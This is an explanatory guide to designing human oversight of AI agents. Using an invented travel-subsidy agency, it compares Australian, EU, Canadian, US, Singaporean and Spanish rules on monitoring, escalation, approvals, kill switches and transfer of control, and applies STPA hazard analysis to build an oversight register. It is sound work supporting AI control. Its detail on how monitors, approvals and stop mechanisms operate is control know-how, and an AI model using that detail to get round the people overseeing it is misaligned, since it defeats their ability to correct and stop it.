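# Designing human oversight for AI systems: when to monitor, when to escalate and when to hand over control

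## What human oversight of an AI system is, and its three kinds of condition

Human oversight of an AI system is the set of arrangements that let people understand what the system is doing, intervene, and stop or correct it. Oversight is needed more when a system acts as well as advises. An AI agent, for instance, plans and takes actions over several steps, such as updating a record and then making a payment. A mistake in one of those steps can affect a member of the public before anyone has checked it. The people responsible therefore have to decide in advance when somebody should watch the system, when it should wait for approval, and when it should hand the work over entirely.

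In an invented example, a government agency uses an AI agent to handle travel subsidy claims. The agent decides the claims and issues the payments itself, handling 2,000 claims a day, or about 4 a minute. Four case officers work alongside it, and each can review 60 claims a day.

In monitoring, an officer watches the agent's work while it goes on paying claims. On an ordinary morning, her screen shows how many claims the agent has approved, refused and paid. When the share of approvals rises slowly, she opens a few claims to see why, finds that a school term has just started, and leaves the agent alone.

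A little later the agent reaches a claim for $4,800, in a scheme where most claims are for less than $200. It escalates the claim by holding that one payment and asking a second officer to review it. The officer reads the receipts and approves a smaller sum, while the agent works through the rest of the queue.

In the afternoon the agent loses its connection to the register of past payments and can no longer check whether it has already paid a claim. It stops deciding claims, holds all payments and sounds an alarm. The first officer then takes over the queue in a transfer of control, which makes her responsible for the claims until she hands them back.

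An oversight condition is a situation, defined in advance, that calls for one of these responses.

| | Monitoring | Escalation | Transfer of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | A person watches the system and may step in | The system holds one action or case and asks a person to review and approve it | The system stops being in charge of a task and a person takes it over |
| Who acts | The operator, if she sees a reason to | The reviewer, every time | The operator |
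| Does the system keep working? | Yes | Yes, except on the held case | Not on that task |
| Who is in charge afterwards? | The system, unless the operator stepped in to take over | The system, though the reviewer has settled one case | The operator, until she hands the task back |

The operator is the person who watches the running system and can take control of it. The reviewer is the person who approves, changes or rejects what the system escalates. One officer may do both jobs on the same day, but the jobs need different screens and different powers.

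The three responses differ most when no officer is present. If all four officers go to lunch, the agent still pays the claims they were only monitoring, an escalated claim waits, and after a transfer of control the whole queue waits. A designer who mistakes one kind of condition for another therefore also changes, perhaps without noticing, which claims are paid while the officers are away.

The end of an intervention needs as much care as its start. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) requires, among other things, that people can tell when an intervention begins and ends, and that the interface shows how person and system share control before, during and after it. In the invented agency, if the connection to the register came back and the agent resumed work without notice while the officer was still clearing the queue, both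 might pay the same claim.

### Criterion 36 of the Australian standard

The three-way distinction appears in almost these terms in the *Australian Government AI technical standard*, version 1 of which dates from July 2025. The standard is from the Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the Australian Government on digital policy and investment. Criterion 36, under Statement 10 on human-centred design, is an instruction to define human oversight and control mechanisms, followed by eight explanatory notes.

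According to the opening note, designers should identify the situations that a human needs to supervise and monitor, the conditions that the system needs to escalate "to a supervisor or operator for further review and approval", and the conditions that should trigger a transfer of control to a supervisor or operator. The note does not distinguish the supervisor's job from the operator's, and it gives no test for deciding which kind a condition is.

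The next kind of condition covers the system states, errors and other information that an informed human should be able to both observe and comprehend. A warning light marked "degraded" would let the officer in the invented agency observe that something had happened to the agent, but she would need to know that the agent could no longer check for duplicate payments before she could comprehend the problem and act on it.

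Designers must also define how authorised internal users can intervene in a timely way, override a decision, or take over the system in a way that auditors can trace. Overriding one decision is a much smaller step than taking over the queue, and an agency may well give the two powers to different staff. The note gives no figure for "timely". At 4 claims a minute, the agent will decide about 40 more claims if an officer takes ten minutes to find the right button.

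Under a further note on records, agencies should keep the subsets of inputs and outputs that may result in harm, for monitoring, auditing, contesting or validation. Staff can then trace false positives to the inputs that triggered them and review the false negatives that did harm. If a "positive" in the invented agency is a claim that the agent flags as ineligible, a false positive is an eligible traveller who is not paid, and a false negative is a payment to an ineligible one. Keeping only subsets is a weakness, because a designer can choose records in advance only for the harms she has thought of. An agency with 2,000 claims a day could probably record them all, though the note on privacy and security weighs against this, because it limits people's access to what they need to know. An officer who checks train fares, for example, may not need to know why the claimant was travelling to a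 hospital.

Under the remaining notes, designers should identify situations in which a supervising human might become disengaged, meaning that her attention or active judgement lapses, and design the system to attract the operator's attention. They should map each oversight and control requirement to the risk it mitigates. They should also identify the personas the arrangement needs and define their roles. The invented agency needs at least an operator, a reviewer and somebody with the authority to restart the agent.

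### How far the criterion binds

The Digital Transformation Agency marks each criterion in the standard as required or recommended. Criterion 36 is required, so an agency must satisfy it to meet the standard. However, the distinction between monitoring, escalation and transfer of control appears only in the explanatory notes, which "are not mandatory but are intended to support understanding" unless the text specifies otherwise. On a strict reading, an agency can therefore satisfy Criterion 36 with other oversight mechanisms, without sorting its conditions into these three kinds.

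Under the general rule, a note is mandatory only where the text specifies it, and "This includes", which opens the notes to Criterion 36, hardly does so. An auditor might object that this wording is firmer than "This may include", which opens the notes to Criterion 9, on auditability, but the difference is weak support for treating the Criterion 36 notes as mandatory.

The better reason to follow the notes is to prepare for Criterion 97, which is also required and obliges agencies to perform controllability testing that verifies human oversight and control. An agency that answered Criterion 36 with one sentence about a responsible officer would have almost nothing to test.

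The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released the standard on 31 July 2025 and encouraged agencies to begin applying it. Its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), whose second version took effect on 15 December 2025, sets the mandatory requirements. The policy applies, with some exceptions, to all non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. It strongly recommends the technical standard but does not require it, according to a summary by ACS (2025), the professional association for Australia's technology sector. An agency that adopts the standard is accountable for meeting it, including when an outside supplier built the system.

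The invented agency would also have to settle whether the standard covers its system. The standard covers AI for administrative decision-making but excludes "automated decision-making", though agencies may choose to apply it there. The exclusion probably refers to fixed-rule automation, because it is listed with robotic process automation and scripts that a human could repeat. If so, an AI agent that decides claims is in scope. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) removed most of the remaining doubt on 4 June 2026, when it published an addendum for agentic AI that leaves all the existing criteria in force.

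### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

The addendum relies on two older labels. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to maintain oversight of agentic systems through a human-in-the-loop or a human-on-the-loop model. Its list of key terms describes human-in-the-loop as a system where a person reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision, and human-on-the-loop as a system that operates by itself while a person supervises it as a whole and intervenes when needed. The Digital Transformation Agency gives the on-the-loop model as its example of suitable oversight for agents.

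Neither label specifies when a person must act. "When needed" doesn't define when a person is needed. Human-in-the-loop means that a person makes every decision it covers, but the designer still has to choose which decisions those are. The invented agency's four officers can together review only 240 claims a day, or 12 per cent of the total, and the label provides no way to choose which 240.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, attribute much of the confusion to the loop metaphor. People apply "human-in-the-loop", they note, both to an annotator who repeatedly supplies labels at a learning system's request and to a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test instead, based on whether the process would have produced a decision without the person. If not, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the system would have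 gone ahead by default, but the person could have prevented or changed the result, the person is on the loop and works as a switch.

The test distinguishes arrangements that look nearly identical on a screen. A payment that waits until an officer approves it has to pass a gate. If the payment goes out after ten minutes unless an officer vetoes it, she has only a switch. An influential scale of automation levels puts these arrangements next to each other, at levels 5 and 6. For an agency with busy officers, the difference is much larger than one step, because a payment that an officer overlooks is delayed under the first arrangement but sent under the second.

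Gate and switch correspond fairly well to escalation and monitoring, but they describe a person's part in one decision process, and a system usually contains several. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. The driver is in the loop for the lane change and on the loop for the route. Similarly, an officer in the invented agency can be a gate for the $4,800 claim and a switch for everything else that morning, so a single label for the whole system would be wrong for one of those roles.

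The term "on the loop" also covers oversight at very different times. Baum and Laux apply it to a person who watches in real time, a person who reviews logs daily or weekly, and a person who sets limits before the system runs and revises them later. Only a person who can act before a decision takes effect can change that decision. An agency could therefore truthfully report a human on the loop even if its only oversight was an officer's weekly review of the logs.

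This vocabulary has no separate label for transfer of control. The word "intervenes" covers it along with much smaller acts, such as correcting one payment, and the phrase doesn't specify who runs the queue afterwards. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), an engineering proposal, treats the choice of a human-in-the-loop design as a first step. The team must still specify when a person comes in, who that person is, what the interaction consists of and which channel it uses, and the "when" requires explicit and precise trigger conditions. The addendum's own notes partly do this by including human review at key stages, human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions, and documented escalation pathways. These are more useful to a designer than the choice between "in" and "on".

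### Oversight and control

Criterion 36 joins "oversight" and "control" in one phrase, but writers on management distinguish them. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) starts from research on company boards, in which control is the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight is watching over what others do without doing it oneself. In the paper's adaptation to AI, control is operational and acts before or while the system runs, to prevent failures. Oversight either comes after the event or is part of policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them, or gives people an incentive to avoid the next one. Oversight can therefore prevent harm only if it is combined with a control. For example, the officer who sees approvals climbing also needs a way to hold payments.

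By this usage, the invented agency's escalation rule and takeover procedure are controls, and a monthly audit of paid claims is oversight. Monitoring is oversight that turns into control when the operator steps in. The boundary between oversight and control depends partly on where one draws the edge of the system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with human quality inspectors. The same inspectors may count as overseers outside the machine or as humans in the loop of one larger system. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, provided it states clearly how the supervision works and what it is for. They also insist that the developer or deployer argue that the method is sufficient for the risk in question, because naming a human in the loop does not demonstrate meaningful supervision.

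The Digital Transformation Agency uses "human oversight" more widely, for mechanisms through which people supervise, approve or audit what an AI system does. The wide sense is more convenient for design work because monitoring, escalation and transfer of control share staff and have to fit together. The narrow distinction is still useful for checking each measure, since a measure that can only detect a wrong payment should not appear in the plan as one that prevents it.

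The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), calls the handover "transfer of control" and defines it as a change in who controls the system, in which one party's "disengagement" complements the other's "engagement". Disengagement there means releasing the controls, whereas in Criterion 36 a disengaged supervisor has stopped paying attention.

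## What governments ask for

An agency that follows Criterion 36 must set its own conditions for monitoring, escalation and transfer of control. Several governments have published texts that name some of these conditions. Most of these governments want a person involved when an AI system does something serious or hard to undo, but they differ on whether the person must approve the action beforehand. Their texts give designers much less guidance on transfer of control.

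### Who has to comply

The EU's AI Act creates the strongest legal duty. Article 14 requires providers, the organisations that supply high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). Article 26 sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must appoint overseers with competence, training and authority, and suspend use if a risk or malfunction arises, according to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a commentary from a German engineering association.

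For the standalone systems listed in Annex III to the Act, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027. The Council of the EU adopted this postponement on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Shumaker's client alert, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Another law firm, Morgan Lewis, advises businesses in *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) to treat the change as extra time, not a relaxation of the rules. This is sensible advice for public agencies too, because oversight is hard to add to a finished system.

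In Canada and the United States, the binding rules are instructions from central government to its own departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* dates from 2019 and makes a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for compliance. A breach can lead to any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board considers appropriate, with separate consequences for institutions and individuals. The Secretariat amended the directive in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The impact levels and requirements below come from the April 2023 version, so a department should check them against the current text.

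The American text is the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually known as M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, issued it on 3 April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as a person's rights, safety or access to government services. OMB gave agencies 365 days to document that they follow the practices. Agencies must safely stop using any high-impact system that falls short.

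However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Limited pilots are also exempt if the officer certifies them and the agency meets certain other conditions.

The Australian, Singaporean and Spanish texts have less force. The June 2026 addendum from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) separates criteria that agencies "must" meet from those they "should" meet. But the DTA describes the addendum as best-practice guidance, and it lists no penalty. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) offers its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as guidance to any organisation that deploys AI agents. Version 1.5 dates from 20 May 2026, with an update on 5 June.

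Spain's supervisory agency for AI, AESIA (2025), last revised its guide to Article 14 on 10 December 2025, before the EU adopted its amendments, and said it would update the guide afterwards. The guide is not legally binding, but an organisation that ignored it would still have to satisfy Article 14.

Adding an officer at the end of the process doesn't usually exempt an agency from these rules. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies to partial as well as full automation, and its examples of administrative decisions include assessing applications for benefits. OMB likewise treats AI as potentially high-impact with or without human oversight.

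The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced new data protection rules on automated decisions, which depend partly on whether a person's involvement was "meaningful". *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, a commentary by the law firm Kennedys, advises organisations to watch for secondary legislation that defines the word. Kennedys also reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, planned updated guidance for spring 2026. The Dutch regulator had already published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. An officer in the invented agency who saw only the agent's own summary of a claim would struggle to meet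 that requirement.

### The conditions side by side

Apart from Criterion 36 itself, none of these texts sorts its conditions into monitoring, escalation and transfer of control. Sorted that way, they look like this:

| | What a person watches for | What a person approves | When a person takes over or stops the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (DTA addendum) | Agents' behaviour in real time, including outside agents and tools | Key stages; irreversible or high-risk actions | "If risks emerge" |
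| Singapore (IMDA) | Alerts, such as attempted unauthorised access or repeated tool failures | High-stakes, irreversible or atypical actions | When somebody has to enter sensitive data, such as a password |
| EU (Article 14) | Anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance | Matches from remote biometric identification (two people) | No condition, but a stop function is compulsory |
| Spain (AESIA) | For aid decisions: compliance with policy, accuracy and consistency | Usually every action of a high-risk system | No condition, but immediate deactivation must be possible |
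| Canada (directive, 2023 wording) | Unintended outcomes, on a schedule | Every final decision at the two higher impact levels | No condition, but higher-impact systems need a continuity plan |
| United States (OMB) | Unforeseen circumstances; changes to the system, its context or its data | No specific action | No condition, but a fail-safe where practicable |

The Australian entry for approval is based on a generous reading, because the DTA refers to "intervention" in irreversible or high-risk actions, which does not necessarily mean approval in advance.

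### What a person should watch for

These duties range from live monitoring to periodic checks that a quarterly report could cover. The DTA expects real-time monitoring of agents and mentions a "control tower" as one tool for it. OMB requires testing and periodic human review, where feasible, and the Canadian directive requires checks on outcomes at scheduled intervals.

The slower kind of monitoring can reveal a pattern that nobody would see in a single claim. A review might show that the invented agency's agent had begun to refuse valid claims after a rise in train fares. But the agent would decide about 40,000 claims between monthly reviews. An agency with a fast system therefore needs live monitoring as well, which only the DTA's addendum and IMDA's framework clearly cover.

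The phrase "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" in Article 14 covers nearly everything that can go wrong with an AI system, so it gives a designer little idea of what to put on the screen. IMDA is more concrete, and suggests alerts for logged events, such as an attempt at unauthorised access or several failed attempts to use a tool, and statistical techniques to detect unusual sequences of actions. A person then deals with what the software finds.

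IMDA favours this arrangement because agents make decisions so quickly that it is hard for oversight mechanisms to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. IMDA also warns that continuous oversight by human approvers can cause alert fatigue and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking.

Watching for unauthorised access and failed tools would not reveal an agent that was simply unfair. AESIA's example of a system that grants aid to families is closer to the invented agency's problem. In that example, the officials in charge should receive plain-language information about whether the awards follow policy, how accurate the predictions are, and how consistently the system treats similar families. An agent could run for months without a technical error while paying rural travellers less than urban ones for the same journey,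 and of the measures described here, only the consistency check would be likely to expose it.

Article 14 also covers automation bias. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on it too much. A training course could arguably meet this requirement, but an officer who remembered the course might still approve claims too quickly. AESIA recommends a more demanding measure, a test mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the organisation can see whether its staff notice them.

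### When a person has to approve

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, drawing on work published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University:

- *Agent proposes, human operates.* A person reviews and approves every action. The invented agency would need 34 officers to approve each claim just once.
- *Agent and human collaborate.* The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment. The person can also pause the agent or take over its work at any time. In the invented agency, every payment would wait for an officer.
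- *Agent operates, human approves.* The agent waits for a person only when something has failed or the next step is critical. IMDA's examples of critical steps are deleting a database and paying out more than a set sum. The $4,800 claim would wait, and most others would not.
- *Agent operates, human observes.* The agent needs no approval while it works, though people may audit its actions afterwards.

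These levels describe possible arrangements but do not settle which one a task needs. Every payment is a "significant step" at the second level, but at the third, only payments above a certain size count as critical. Four officers can review a total of 240 claims a day, so the choice between these two levels determines whether the service can run.

The levels also measure only an agent's autonomy. IMDA separately considers an agent's "action-space", the actions that its tools and permissions allow. An agent that can search every file but change none of them may need very little approval, however freely it works. The designer of the invented agency's system could therefore reduce the number of approvals officers have to give by removing one of the agent's powers, such as the ability to change a claimant's bank details.

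AESIA is much stricter than IMDA or the DTA. For high-risk systems, it usually recommends human-in-the-loop oversight of every action, even when the volume is high. In its aid example, a public official checks the proposed amount for every family. AESIA does not particularly recommend human-on-the-loop oversight for these systems, because harm to someone's fundamental rights may be difficult to reverse by the time a person steps in.

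IMDA, by contrast, calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, and AESIA concedes that there are often too many actions for people to intervene in every one. AESIA's argument is strongest where a delay does lasting damage. A family that misses a rent payment because the system refused its claim may lose its home before anyone reverses the decision. The argument is weaker for a $40 train fare that the agency can repay next week. AESIA's advice is also stricter than the law it explains, because Article 14 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

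Part of this disagreement is easy to miss because the texts use the same terms. AESIA uses "on the loop" for a person who intervenes after the action, while the DTA uses it for a person who supervises the system as it runs. An agency that took the term from the DTA and the method from AESIA could end up with no live supervision.

The Canadian directive takes a middle course by basing the need for human involvement on the effects of the decision. A system may make decisions without direct human involvement at Level I, where the effects are often reversible and brief, and at Level II, where they are likely to be reversible and short-term. At Level III the effects can be difficult to reverse, and at Level IV they are often irreversible. At both of these higher levels, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a person must make the final decision.

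Most travel claims would probably belong at Level I or II, but a claimant who could not afford the fare to a hospital appointment might suffer harm that no later payment would repair. Under the directive, a formal impact assessment sets the level for the whole system rather than for each claim, so an agency would need its own rule for escalating unusual cases.

The directive also requires systems to be approved before they operate, by the department's deputy head at Level III and by the Treasury Board at Level IV. This approval happens once, before any claimant is involved, and cannot replace the review of individual cases.

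The addendum from Australia's DTA contains two relevant criteria. AGT.1.2, which agencies must meet, includes human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions. An officer who recalls a payment an hour after the agent sent it has arguably intervened, but by then the claimant may have spent the money. AGT.3.6, which agencies only "should" meet, comes closer to escalation. Its notes include escalation protocols and human reviews for each decision point, and safeguards that prevent agents from bypassing approvals.

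Human review at each decision point is more workable if it means that each point needs a way to refer cases to a person, and that the designer specifies which cases to refer. Taken literally, it would require an officer to review every one of the invented agency's 2,000 daily claims, probably more than once.

Article 14 requires human approval in only one case, remote biometric identification, in which a system picks a person out of a population by features such as the face. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If the second person can see that the first has confirmed the match, the checks are hardly separate, so the interface should probably hide the first answer.

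The two-person requirement has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Governments have particular reason to use such systems in these fields. For all other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, which Baum and Laux call a switch. It leaves the designer to decide whether overseers must also approve outputs first, which Baum and Laux call a gate.

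OMB requires human oversight and intervention "suitable for high-impact use cases" but does not name any action that needs approval. A footnote explains that waiting for a person's approval is sometimes impracticable, because an AI safety mechanism may have to act immediately to prevent harm.

OMB does, however, require agencies to give individuals affected by AI-enabled decisions access to a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal. This is useful because an agent escalates only the cases that meet its rules for escalation. If the invented agency's agent confidently refused a valid claim, it might never send the case to an officer, but the claimant would have a strong reason to ask for a review.

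### When a person takes over

Governments have written more about stopping a system than about taking over its work. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state, where it does no further harm. The article does not specify when they should do so. Deployers must suspend use when a risk or malfunction arises, but that condition is very broad.

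The DTA's addendum similarly says authorised staff should be able to pause or stop an agent if risks emerge. AGT.3.4, a "must" criterion, covers fail-safes such as automatic rollbacks and minimum technical requirements for kill switches, which shut a system down quickly. These provisions don't specify which risks justify a shutdown or who decides the claims afterwards.

That second question is serious for a busy service. If the invented agency stopped its agent, the four officers could decide only 240 claims a day, and the backlog would grow by 1,760 a day. AESIA recommends having a business continuity plan as well as a deactivation mechanism, so that the service can recover. The Canadian directive requires such plans for higher-impact systems in case they become unavailable. A plan might let the officers pay the most urgent claims first, or pay small claims without the usual checks, until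 the agent was working again.

IMDA gives the most specific condition for a takeover. It suggests configuring an agent so that the user can take control when somebody has to enter sensitive data, such as a password. This transfer lasts a few seconds and covers one small step, so it's a limited model for taking over a whole queue.

IMDA also recommends that the system deny an action by default if the approval process fails, either because the supervisors are unreachable or because the agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval rule covers. In the invented agency, the system should deny the payment but keep the claim open, so that a traveller doesn't lose money she is owed because no officer was available.

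### What the texts leave open

These texts contain almost no numbers for designing oversight. IMDA gives the example of a payment above a "predefined amount" but lets the organisation set the amount. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how fast they respond, but sets no target for either. Article 14 does not specify how quickly an overseer must be able to stop a system, and OMB does not define a "timely" human review. OMB's exact numbers are administrative deadlines. Agencies had 365 days to document their practices and have 30 days to report a waiver.

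Staffing gets even less attention. Only one rule in the comparison sets a minimum number of overseers. It requires two people to verify a biometric match but does not limit how many matches the same two people may verify in a day, so a deployer could comply even if both officers were exhausted.

A European standard, EN 18229-1, may eventually fill part of the gap. It covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and was still under development in February 2026, according to VDE. Its planned topics include how oversight relates to risk management, the technical measures inside the system, and what providers must tell deployers about the competence overseers need. VDE does not list response times or staffing levels among the topics.

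General rules leave out numbers for a good reason. AESIA applies the same article to an insulin pump and to a system that grants aid, and a response time that suited one would be unsuitable for the other. But without them, an agency can satisfy much of the wording with one officer and a stop button, whatever the volume of work.

OMB's memorandum partly remedies this by requiring an agency to complete an impact assessment before it deploys a high-impact system. An internal reviewer who did not work on the system's development must comment on the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. If the invented agency included its payment limit, response times and staffing in its assessment, a named official would have to sign a document stating that the agency has four officers and 2,000 claims a day.

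## Matching each oversight measure to a risk

An agency that has to choose its own conditions, time limits and staffing can record its choices in an oversight register, a table that links each risk to an oversight condition, a measure, a responsible person and a test. The Digital Transformation Agency calls for such a mapping in its notes to Criterion 36 but provides no template. The table should also include time limits, because a measure taken too late won't prevent the harm.

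A designer can build the register in five steps:

1. List the harms the system could do.
2. Find the causes of each harm.
3. Decide which causes the system can prevent by itself.
4. Sort the conditions that remain into monitoring, escalation, transfer of control or an automatic safe state.
5. Give each condition a measure, a person, a time limit and a test.

A team that starts at step 5, with four officers and a screen, will probably give the officers work whether or not it reduces any risk.

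### What the system can prevent by itself

Criterion 38 requires agencies to analyse and assess harms. Its only note recommends functional safety standards, which engineers use for control systems whose failure could hurt people, without naming any. The invented agency's list of harms might begin with an eligible traveller getting no money, the agency paying a claim twice, and a stranger learning about somebody's hospital visit.

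Criterion 39 requires mechanisms for prevention, detection and intervention. Most of the measures in its notes can work without a person while the system is running. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests designing a system to avoid the sources of harm, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor itself for faults and log what it detects. People are involved mainly in intervention, which includes warnings, manual override and transfer of control, as well as automatic recovery to a safe state.

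This is a sensible order of work. A payment system that rejects a second payment with the same claim number is cheaper and more reliable than an officer who looks for duplicates among 2,000 claims. But it will not catch a traveller who submits one train ticket under two claim numbers, so the designer has to assign that remaining risk to a person.

The DTA's addendum for agentic AI, which pairs nine sources of risk with guidance and criteria, is a partial model for the register. For example, it links a lack of clear decision points to cascading errors and recommends approvals and bounded planning. A designer could use the nine pairs to check her list of harms. They are too general to replace it, because an officer couldn't tell from "undetected drift" which number to look at or when to worry.

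### Finding the causes

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. In one established method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst goes through the components one at a time and considers how each could fail and what would happen as a result. In the invented agency, she would consider the software that reads receipts, the register of past payments and the connection between them.

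FMEA works well for failures of individual parts, but an accident can also happen when every part works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced false sensor signals when they unfolded. Engineers expected this noise but left it out of the software requirements, so the software treated it as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The invented agency would have a similar accident if an officer and the agent each correctly approved the same claim and both paid it.

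System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in the handbook, looks for unsafe interactions as well as failures. It has four steps.

The analyst starts by listing losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a traveller missing a hospital appointment because she could not pay the fare. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances, such as "the service has refused an eligible claim". It should describe the whole system, so "the officer is distracted" is a cause, not a hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. The analyst then rewrites each hazard as a constraint, such as "the service must not refuse an eligible claim". A second constraint covers what must happen if it does. For example, somebody must find the mistake and pay the claim before the traveller's appointment.

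Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. In the invented agency, the programme manager is at the top, with the officers below her, then the agent, then the payment system. Downward arrows show commands, such as "hold payments", and upward arrows show feedback, such as the refusal rate. For each responsibility, the analyst works out what the person or software must know to carry it out, and which feedback would supply that knowledge. The drawing alone can reveal an officer who sees refusals climb but has no power to suspend them, or two people who can give the agent conflicting commands. A downward arrow means only that a command is possible, not that anyone will send it or that the system will obey.

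The analyst then takes each command and considers how it could be hazardous. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways, which apply to "hold payments" as follows:

- *Nobody gives a necessary command.* The agent goes on paying claims after it loses access to past payments.
- *Somebody gives an unsafe command.* An officer holds payments when nothing is wrong, and travellers miss their appointments.
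- *The command comes too early or too late.* An officer holds payments after the duplicates have gone out.
- *The command stops too soon or lasts too long.* An officer lifts the hold before the register of past payments is up to date.

Finally, the analyst looks for the reasons, which *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sorts into four classes by where in the control loop the problem lies. If the hold came too late, the officer may have seen the alarm and misjudged it, or the alarm may never have reached her screen. She may have pressed the button promptly, but the command did not reach the agent. Or the agent may have stopped at once, while payments already queued at the bank still went out. Training the officer would help only if she had misjudged the alarm.

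Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods did and many more, at a lower cost. They advocate the method and cite workshop presentations as evidence, so an agency should treat the claim with some caution. STPA is also a method, not a functional safety standard, though the note to Criterion 38 is only guidance. For a claims service, STPA's main advantage is that it covers officers and software in the same analysis. FMEA is still a quick way to check the underlying connections and databases.

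### A test for sorting the conditions

The analysis produces a list of conditions but does not sort them into the kinds in Criterion 36. The test below is a synthesis for sorting them. It is not part of the Australian standard or any other government's rules, so an auditor cannot hold an agency to it.

1. Could a person act before the harm is done? If not, the system needs an automatic safe state, or the agency should refuse the use.
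2. If a person could act in time, can the system recognise the condition? If it cannot, the condition needs monitoring.
3. If the system can recognise the condition, can it safely hold the affected case and go on working? If it can, the condition needs escalation. If its continued operation would be unsafe, the condition needs transfer of control.

In the first question, "act" covers everything from noticing the problem to stopping it. The notes to Criterion 41 suggest several metrics, including the reaction time when human control is needed. An agency should measure this time with its own staff before it answers the question.

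An automatic safe state works only for conditions the system can detect. If the system could not detect the problem and nobody could act in time, the agency should remove the power that makes the harm possible, such as the ability to change bank details. If the service needs that power, the agency should not use an agent for the task.

The second question is whether software can detect the error itself as well as its symptoms. Software can easily count refusals and sound an alert when they rise, but it can't necessarily tell whether the agent has begun to misread receipts or a school holiday has produced more ineligible claims. The agent may be unable to distinguish a receipt it has misread from one it has read correctly. The alert is useful, but a person still has to interpret it.

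Some conditions seem to belong in two classes. Suppose a traveller in the invented agency changed her bank details an hour before she claimed. The agent can hold her payment and carry on, so this calls for escalation. If 30 travellers changed their details in the same morning, somebody might have broken into their accounts, and every payment that day would be suspect, so this calls for transfer of control. The designer should write two conditions and set a numerical threshold between them.

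Transfer of control suits the loss of the connection to past payments better than escalation does. The agent recognises the problem and any one claim could wait, which are reasons to escalate, but the fault affects every claim. Escalation would send the officers 240 claims an hour, as many as they can review in a day. With transfer of control, a safe state would cover the minutes before an officer takes over.

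A harder case is a $40 claim for a hospital trip the next morning, supported by a blurred receipt. The agent can detect that the receipt is unclear and work on other claims, but the traveller cannot wait. Escalation is safe only if a reviewer reaches the claim that day. If none does, the agent should probably pay the fare and leave the receipt to be checked later, because a wrong payment of $40 does less harm than a missed appointment. This departs from the advice of Singapore's IMDA to deny an action when the approval process fails. That advice makes more sense for a large or suspicious payment. When it is unclear which class a condition belongs to, the designer should compare what would happen under each response if no officer came.

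### Four rows of a register

The invented agency's register might include these rows. The limits are also invented, and a real agency would have to calculate its own from its error rates and staff numbers.

| Risk | Condition | Measure | Person | Time limit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal | Refusals rise for one region or type of journey without a known reason (monitoring) | The screen shows refusal rates by group; the operator checks a sample and can suspend refusals | Operator | Check a sample within 2 hours | Submit valid test claims that the agent will refuse, and record whether the operator notices |
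| Duplicate payment | A claim resembles a paid one but does not match it exactly (escalation) | The agent holds the payment and displays both claims side by side | Reviewer | Decide within 1 working day | Submit near-copies of paid test claims, and check both the hold and the decision |
| Privacy leak | An outgoing letter contains details from another claimant's file (automatic safe state) | A filter blocks the letter and stops all others | Privacy officer, who decides when letters resume | Block before sending; officer responds within 1 hour | Put an invented claimant's details in test letters |
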